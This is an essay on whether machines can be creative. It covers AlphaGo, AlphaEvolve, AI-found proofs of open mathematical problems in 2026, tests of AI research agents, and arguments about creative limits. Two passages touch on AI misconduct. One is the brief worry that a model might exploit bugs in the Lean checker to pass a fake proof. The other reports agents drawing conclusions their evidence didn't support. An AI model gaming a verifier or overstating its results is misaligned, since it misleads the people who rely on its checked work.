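The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played so early. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and the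 match by four games to one.

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, one part of the program proposed moves, another estimated the chance of winning from the resulting positions, and a search compared many possible continuations. It could therefore choose a move that people almost never play if it seemed to improve the program's chance of winning.

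In Boden's terms, move 37 was exploratory because it broke a convention about good play but stayed within the rules of Go. People can find such moves too. Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, which AlphaGo had also rated a one-in-ten-thousand choice.

### How does generate-and-test search work?

AlphaGo's search is one version of a general method in which a program generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 improves on what people already have. A program that tries 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one improvement, and one that tries 50,000 has a 99% chance. But the scoring has to be reliable. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates, it will accept about 100 bad candidates for every good one, and somebody will have to sort through them.

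AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses this method to improve computer programs. It works in five steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that scores any new version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with some other good versions and their scores.
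3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the changed version and measures how well it does.
5. Good versions go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database keeps a range of good versions in partly separate populations, because a search that only refines the current best version can get stuck. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, partly connected groups had a similar advantage over groups whose members could all copy each other.

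One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. The saving from AlphaEvolve's method grows when a computer splits large matrices into smaller ones. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices means applying the method five times over, which takes (48 ÷ 49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as Strassen's.

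Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. This is exploratory creativity too, since people had already defined each problem and what would count as a better answer.

### Which open problems have machines solved?

A proof is usually harder to score than a program, because an expert has to read it. Many researchers now use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to confirm that a proof has no gaps. A mathematician must still check that the Lean statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

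Company announcements rarely show how often machines fail. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its Astra model in August 2026, it admitted that the model had failed on other major problems but didn't say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that counts failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom runs a website that listed 652 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he chose 68 that he considered both difficult and important. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to write a Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

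The test may understate what the models can do, because a model gets no credit for a correct proof that it can't write in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large OpenAI release that month. That total includes solutions by people or machines, regardless of cost, while Astra's score of 3% reflects a single cheap attempt at each problem.

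On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published results therefore cover about 9% of the problems.

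*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Some papers were also very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one "straight into the bin".

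The most famous result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Each complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The inputs at which the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

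The difference affects how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a number x. The error is at most roughly x^(7/8) with the 7/8 result and x^(1/2) with the full hypothesis. If x is 10^24, those limits are about 10^21 and 10^12, so the full hypothesis makes the limit about a billion times smaller.

Human experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The release also included a second proof with a weaker limit of 11/12. The mathematician Alexander Dunn said in October that he believed the second proof was correct, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*.

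On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate programs had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

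The extra checkers guard against bugs in Lean itself. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions.

The proof is therefore very likely correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof may become easier to study. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026)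 reports that one team has cut it to about 76,000 lines.

In September, OpenAI had also claimed a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, which shows that a singularity can arise even when no external force pushes the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described their result as a claim at the time.

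### Do the proofs contain new ideas?

A correct proof of an open problem is new and useful, so it meets the standard definition of creativity, though it can consist entirely of familiar ideas.

The May disproof is a strong example of combinational creativity. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques helped solve other important problems.

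Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's October release. The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. The model had used it to solve two very different problems where Sauer hadn't thought to apply it, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

The quasi-Riemann proof also draws on techniques that human mathematicians had developed, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers in a set remain after removing multiples of certain primes.

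Another result from the October release comes closer to a change of approach. It concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They could have extended that result to fractions with a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's proof does not use such a formula. However, it depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

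The originality of the full Riemann proof is harder to judge. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said solving the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In Boden's terms, the first would be transformational and the second combinational.

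The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", which suggests that it combines much existing work. But according to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37, and expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a proof that a person and a machine found together. The quasi-Riemann result is better evidence of what AI can do with less guidance, though OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and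 Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

Machines are now producing eminent work in mathematics, even if most of it combines and extends existing ideas. Boden says the same of most eminent work by people, so this isn't a reason to dismiss it. No known example is yet a clear case of a machine changing the rules of a field.

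### Can machines come up with good research ideas?

An open problem in mathematics is already a precise question, but in most sciences researchers first have to find a question worth asking, and testing an answer can take months.

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared proposals by 49 experts in language processing with proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven topics, such as reducing social bias in language models. For each topic, the model wrote 4,000 short ideas, and a program removed the near-duplicates, leaving only about 200. The model then ranked these and developed the best, so the method was a generate-and-test search that used a language model's rankings as the score.

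The researchers had a language model rewrite all the proposals in a similar style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, and those written by human experts averaged 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The comparison may have been too easy for the model. Most of the experts thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they rated it as about typical for them. The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

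In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on one project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

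Creativity tests that score only a short description of an idea have a serious problem, because reviewers can see that a proposal is unusual but can't easily tell whether it will work. A method that selects ideas for how novel they sound will probably favour some that sound better than they are.

The model in those experiments dates from 2024. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The model worked as an agent, meaning it could run programs and carry out a long task by itself. For each paper, it had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

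Reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was one of the stronger points, at 3 and 2 out of 4, while quality scored only 2 and 1. The agents did all the engineering without help but drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback, who found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Generate-and-test search can't make progress if the program keeps generating versions of the same failed idea, even if the test correctly rejects each one.

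The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. In a further run on one of the papers, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. However, developers have since released stronger models.

### Who chose the problem?

A machine that solves a problem deserves more credit for the idea if it also found the problem, or at least solved it with little guidance. The table compares what people contributed in each case.

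| Work | Who chose the problem | Human guidance after that |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Researchers | They wrote the starting and scoring programs |
| Astra's two Erdős solutions | Thomas Bloom | None during the attempt |
| Most of OpenAI's October proofs | OpenAI | A simple prompt |
| The Riemann proof | Alpöge | Repeated guidance from Alpöge |
| Claude's proposals in the 2024 experiment | Researchers set topics, and the model chose problems within them | None before the first review |
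| The two rejected AI papers | The original authors | None with the engineering |

Nearly all the mathematical successes began with a question that people had already recognised as important. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to think about which conjectures are worth making. The model had the most freedom to choose its own problem in the 2024 experiment, but its lead disappeared once people carried out the ideas.

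Even so, people may not deserve most of the credit for the answers. Riemann's question had been public for 167 years, so choosing it took no special insight. Alpöge's guidance took much more, because he used his own expertise in repeated attempts to move closer to a proof. Yet Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

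People may also have been getting close to a solution without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared parts of his own proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's 900-page draft, and Datta reports that it has gaps.

The Navier–Stokes result led to an open dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI says it applied its model to such problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Just knowing that a problem can be solved is useful, because it means an expensive search is likely to succeed.

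A full record of each conversation and its failed attempts would make such disputes easier to settle. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, according to Leech and colleagues. Outsiders can check many of the other proofs but can't see the exact prompts that led to them.

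## Is there a kind of creativity that machines cannot reach?

No machine has clearly changed the rules of a field yet. Some people argue that none ever will, or that nothing machines produce can count as creative. To make the forecast false, a limit only has to last until the end of 2046, but it has to apply to every kind of machine people build by then.

### Can a machine originate anything?

The oldest argument for a limit on machine creativity comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes her statement that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Applied to all computers, the argument has two premises: a machine does only what people order it to do,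 and people already know what their orders will produce. If both are true, nothing a machine makes is new to them.

Turing denies that people know what their orders will produce. Machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from their instructions. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. He attributes the objection to the assumption that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, anyone who knew the axioms of geometry would know every theorem.

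But creativity requires more than surprise. The number program's answers are unpredictable but useless, so nobody would call it creative. AlphaGo's move 37 is a better example of creativity because it was a good move that no programmer had told AlphaGo to play.

Turing also questions whether a machine does only what people tell it to. He suggests writing a program that resembles a child's mind, then teaching it with rewards, punishments and instructions. The programmer then decides how the machine learns but not everything it learns. Developers build language models in a similar way, choosing the training method and the text. A defender of Lovelace can reply that the model's output still follows from its program and data. But Turing asks who can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

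Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. Most, he suggested, are "subcritical", meaning that one idea leads on average to less than one further idea. If each idea leads to 0.8 others, a single suggestion produces five ideas in all, counting itself, before the process stops. In a "supercritical" mind, where each idea leads to, say, 1.1 others, the ideas can keep multiplying and may grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but admitted that his comparison wasn't a convincing argument that it could.

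Part of Lovelace's objection still applies, because people chose nearly all the problems that machines have solved in mathematics. This is a reason to doubt that machines create on their own, but it doesn't limit what they can produce once someone gives them a problem.

### Can a system trained on past work change the rules?

A language model learns from existing work, while transformational creativity changes the rules behind that work. Some argue that a model can therefore combine what it has seen and explore variations on it, but can't produce work that the old rules exclude.

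*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) applies this argument to agents that write new tools for themselves. In theory, such tools could transform a field. But a language model writes the tools, so the paper concludes that agents remain subject to human limits and can only fill gaps. People have transformed many fields despite having human limits, so the argument needs the further premise that people do this using something their writing doesn't record.

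Non-Euclidean geometry is a good test because *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) and many other works treat it as a standard example of transformation. One of Euclid's axioms, the parallel postulate, amounts to saying that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. For two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove it from the other axioms. In 1733, Girolamo Saccheri assumed it was false, derived a series of strange results, and rejected them as absurd. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently published similar results as a new geometry, in which many parallels pass through the point and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

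Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, propose a way to measure how much such a change matters. They draw a field as a graph in which each rule points to the rules it depends on, then count how many rules depend on the changed one, directly or indirectly. For example, if the formula for the distance between two points depends on Pythagoras's theorem, which depends on the parallel postulate, then changing the theorem affects one other rule and changing the postulate affects two. They prove that the highest count always belongs to an axiom, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on everything that rule depends on.

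To invent the new geometry, a system would have to:

1. Treat the postulate as an assumption it can change, not a fact it has to prove.
2. Replace the postulate and work out what follows.
3. Accept the strange results as a geometry when no contradiction appears.
4. Find grounds for thinking that the geometry is consistent and worth studying.

Training a language model only on text from before 1829, when Lobachevsky published his non-Euclidean geometry, would not rule out its changing Euclid's parallel postulate or working out the consequences. The postulate was in the geometry textbooks, denying it takes one ordinary sentence, and Saccheri had already tried that in 1733. A language model also gives every possible next token some probability, so it could in principle produce any sentence.

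A program can search for rule changes deliberately. Schapiro and colleagues report the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins's view that transformational creativity is a form of exploration in which the search is over sets of rules. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The model changes some of the assumptions behind a problem, keeps the requirements that any solution must meet, and solves the problem under the new assumptions. The method retains a change only if it leads to a meaningfully different set of solutions.

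Choosing among the results is much harder. If a theory has ten axioms, and a program can keep each one or swap it for one of three alternatives, there are 4¹⁰ possible theories, or about a million. Most will probably be contradictory or dull, and no program can always tell whether a set of axioms is free of contradictions.

*Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (2026) argues from such difficulties that new mathematics comes from patterns in the physical world, not from deductive search. It says that even Lobachevsky's geometry had a physical stimulus, though a diffuse one. But people have no general method for detecting contradictions either, and some of the physical clues were already in books. Astronomers had long calculated with triangles on a sphere, whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees, and a model trained on their books would have had the same clues.

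Accepting the strange results of non-Euclidean geometry would probably be the most difficult step for a language model. Saccheri derived many of them and rejected them, and a model that had learned to agree with the experts of 1820 might do the same. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that training pushes language models towards the consensus, while revolutionary work looks wrong to people who accept that consensus. They think that new ideas are easy to produce and that the difficult part is judging which ones are worth pursuing. The best researchers seldom write down how they make these judgements, so models have little to learn from.

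Shalyt and colleagues found no case by July 2026 in which AI had successfully used a new principle in physics or invented a new mathematical framework. Yet they think the evidence increasingly suggests that AI creativity has no fundamental limit. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials. The counterexample was hard to understand at first, but was later explained and generalised in geometric terms. If the main obstacle is that AI lacks training in judgement, developers have twenty years to work on it.

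### Does a new theory need physical experience?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a stronger case from physics. When Albert Einstein began work on general relativity, the only known anomaly in Isaac Newton's theory of gravity was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein therefore couldn't have found his principles by looking for patterns in data. He couldn't have deduced them either, because they were the premises from which he deduced the rest of the theory.

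Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks Einstein found the ideas behind general relativity by imagining physical experiences. A person falling from a roof doesn't feel gravity. Someone in a box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Zahavy argues that a language model can't reason this way because it has only words and no physical experience to connect them to.

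Zahavy suggests that world models, which simulate an environment in which an AI can act, might supply what language models lack. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. His proposal covers only the physical sciences. Mathematics may be easier, as the geometry example suggests, because denying an axiom doesn't require knowing what it feels like to fall. Even in physics, his case rests largely on one discovery and Einstein's account of it, and it leaves open whether a model could learn enough from the many written descriptions of falling.

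One small experiment suggests that a language model can learn which past theories were great reinterpretations without being able to recognise a new one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model pairs of rival explanations and asked which was the reinterpretation. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when every name was replaced. Even then, it still recognised relativity from its formula. But the experiment used only five episodes and a fairly small model, which had to choose between explanations rather than invent one.

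A more direct test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Shalyt and colleagues describe a version proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with a cutoff of 1911, before Einstein completed general relativity. For non-Euclidean geometry, the cutoff would have to be before 1829.

Researchers have begun to build models with such cutoffs. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from books and newspapers published before 1905. Later knowledge can leak into the training text, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about historical events, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak.

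If such a model invented the new geometry without any leakage, that would refute the claim that training on past work prevents transformation. A failure would be much weaker evidence for the claim. These models are small, and there is far less text from before 1829 than from today, so a model could fail because it had learned too little mathematics.

### Is there a mathematical ceiling?

David Cropley argues that language models have a mathematical limit on their creativity. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the idea with the phrase "The cat sat on the". Ending it with "mat" makes sense but is entirely expected, while "red wrench" is unexpected but makes little sense. Cropley therefore treats effectiveness and novelty as opposites. If a word's probability, p, stands for its effectiveness, its novelty is 1 − p, and its creativity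 is the product:

creativity = p × (1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

If a word has probability p, its creativity score is p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². A square can't be negative, so the score can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. If "mat" has a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.09, and a word with a probability of 0.01 scores about 0.01. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity.

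The arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling comes from assuming that novelty is always 1 minus effectiveness. If that were true of all writing, *Macbeth* couldn't score above 0.25 either. Cropley believes people can achieve novelty and effectiveness at once, so he needs to show that the trade-off is real for language models. A word's probability measures how expected it is, not how well it serves the writer's purpose. In a murder mystery, "The cat sat on the evidence" might be both more surprising and more useful than the usual ending.

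The probability of each word also doesn't measure the novelty of a whole work. Suppose a passage has 100 words, each with a probability of 0.5. Every word gets the maximum score. But the probability of the whole passage is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If p is that probability, the passage's novelty is almost 1, but its effectiveness and score are almost 0. The same passage can therefore get the highest possible score or nearly the lowest, depending on whether p is the probability of each word or of the whole passage. Neither score shows whether the passage contains an original idea, because ordinary words can express an idea as original as Lobachevsky's, and a sentence full of rare words can be nonsense.

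The formula's limit also doesn't apply to a program that searches for ideas and checks them. Suppose a model proposes a bridge design once in 1,000 attempts. If we use that probability as the design's effectiveness, the design scores about 0.001. But if engineers test it and find it works perfectly, its effectiveness is 1, its novelty is still 0.999, and its score is 0.999. A program that makes and tests enough proposals will probably find the design.

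AlphaEvolve works this way, and a model can do the same with proofs that Lean checks. Dolan notes that Cropley's calculation assumes simple ways of choosing words and doesn't cover human editing or every prompting strategy. The calculation therefore doesn't apply to many of the systems behind the recent results in mathematics.

Automatic checking helps less with novels, because no program can reliably tell whether a novel is good. Even in fiction, though, trained writers slightly preferred passages by fine-tuned models to passages by their peers. That is some evidence against the idea that AI can only write at an amateur level, although the task only tested imitation.

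Cropley's limit applies only to current designs, and the University of South Australia (2025) quotes him as saying that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture. Even if his calculation is right, it doesn't rule out expert-level creativity in 2046 from a machine with a different design.

### Does creating need intention or experience?

After Hawking warned that machines would overtake people, some replied that certain abilities belong only to humans. Ahlstrom, in *Stephen Hawking's warning on end of the human race is wrong*, calls creativity "the preserve of the human mind". He points out that a chess program can't work as a calculator, and that evolution has given people large brains that learn quickly. The chess example is out of date, because a single language model can now write stories, do arithmetic and prove theorems, and people's ability to learn quickly doesn't show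 that machines can't be creative.

*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, another reply to Hawking, argues that computers will never replicate all human mental abilities. One of its arguments is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In a common version, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The answers are so good that people outside think someone in the room understands the language. Searle concludes that a program could also give suitable answers without understanding them. But the thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so it can't show that a machine's work will be worse than a person's. The article's argument that computers lack consciousness can't show this either.

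The article also cites an argument by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose that does concern output. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see some truths by an insight that no computer program can reproduce. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Penrose holds that a mathematician can still see that they are true. Critics reply that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules that might govern a mathematician's own thinking. Machine proofs of famous problems make it less likely that such an insight gives people much advantage in practice, though they don't refute Penrose, because other truths might still be beyond the reach of machines.

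Other critics say creative work requires a person who means something by it, draws on experience and has something to lose. Live Science quotes Alesha Brown, who runs a publishing consultancy, as saying that no language model has a childhood trauma or moral conflict that makes it risk relationships for a book. If creating requires these things and machines lack them, machines can't create, however good their work looks.

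Suppose a widow and a language model write the same poem about grief, word for word. The widow's poem expresses a real loss and the model's doesn't, which gives readers a good reason to value hers more. But the words are equally original and well chosen, so readers who didn't know who wrote each poem would have no reason to prefer either. The argument therefore supports the claim that authorship matters, but it doesn't show that the machine's output must be worse. Brown herself says it doesn't prove that AI can never match or surpass people.

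Experience could still affect the work itself, because someone who lives through a new kind of event can describe things that no earlier text contains. But reading and imagination can make up for some missing experience. Stephen Crane wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel admired for its realistic battle scenes, without having fought in a war. A machine could also get new material from interviews, cameras or experiments.

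Having something at stake may help people persist with an unpopular idea. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Einstein worked on relativity for a decade, while the AI agents that wrote the two rejected research papers stopped well before using up their budget. But developers might be able to train a machine to persist without giving it anything to lose.

Intention also matters in choosing what to work on. James Lei, a chief executive quoted by Live Science, defines creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose", and a person can supply the purpose. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that even if AI proved all the theorems, mathematics would keep its central creative tasks of deciding which questions matter and developing the concepts that make the answers illuminating. Machines haven't yet shown that they can do these tasks well, but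 they might learn to.

### Which arguments would make the forecast false?

The table separates the arguments that limit what machines can produce from those that affect only what people call it.

| Argument | What would follow if it were sound |
|---|---|
| Machines do only what people order | People could claim credit for the ideas, but the work could be just as good. Machines would fail to create alone only if they could never choose their own problems |
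| Training on past work bars rule changes | Language models could not match the best people at transforming a field |
| New physical principles need physical experience | Language models could not match the best people in physics, though world models might |
| Cropley's ceiling | Systems that work as he assumes could not match professionals, but other designs might |
| Penrose's mathematical insight | No computer could match people at all of mathematics |
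| Creating needs intention, experience or stakes | Machine work might need another name, even if it were as new and as good |

Even if all these arguments are correct, machines could still match the average person. Machines that cannot change a field's rules could also still do exploratory work, which includes much eminent work. This limit would make the forecast false only if outpacing human creativity requires transforming fields as often and as deeply as the best people do, and only if no other kind of machine could do so by the end of 2046.

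Disagreements about what counts as creative may outlast any technical limits. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) expects experts to have trouble agreeing on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden's three kinds of creativity, which originally centred on a human creator, make it easy to classify whatever AI does as sophisticated search and therefore as not really creative. But if an AI searched through sets of rules and produced a geometry as new and useful as Lobachevsky's, the forecast would have come true in that case, even if people didn't call the search creative.

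## How have past forecasts of creative machines turned out?

People have made forecasts like the 2046 claim since the 1950s. Many of the older ones included an event and a date, but they are still hard to score because the forecasters never said who would decide whether a theorem was important or a piece of music was good.

### Which early forecasts came true?

In a 1957 talk, published in 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

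They had some reason for optimism. Their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical basis of mathematics. But people already knew that those theorems were true and worth proving, so the program's success was weak evidence of how soon a machine would find a new one.

The chess prediction came true about thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but they designed the proof themselves and used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. That proof also came almost thirty years late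 and was a much smaller result than the proofs of 2026.

In 1965, Simon made the broader forecast that within twenty years, the same horizon as the claim about 2046, machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985, they were nowhere near it.

Sceptics made mistakes too. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs would write beautiful music, but not soon, because they would first need emotions as complex as ours. He thought that expecting new Chopin or Bach from a cheap, mass-produced music box grossly underestimated the human spirit. He also thought that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored of the game and prefer to talk about poetry, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

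The composer David Cope tested Hofstadter's view of music with a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence. It cut a composer's scores into short fragments, recorded how each one led into the next, and looked for "signatures", short patterns that recur in several works by the same composer. It then joined fragments into a new piece, keeping the signatures intact and following the composer's usual transitions. This is combinational creativity in Boden's terms, and it doesn't require emotions.

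In the 1990s, Hofstadter was shaken by a mazurka the program had written in the style of Chopin. When he played a real Chopin mazurka and one of the program's to an audience at the Eastman School of Music, many of the professional musicians mistook the program's for the real one. Hofstadter worried that music might be shallower than he had believed, but he took some comfort in knowing that the program depended on existing composers for its styles. He had forecast only "not soon", so nobody can say exactly when the forecast failed, but his main reason for it was wrong for at least this kind of music.

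The astrophysicist Piet Hut made a similar mistake about Go. In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, he told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at the game. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years later.

In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so by that wider range his forecast is still open.

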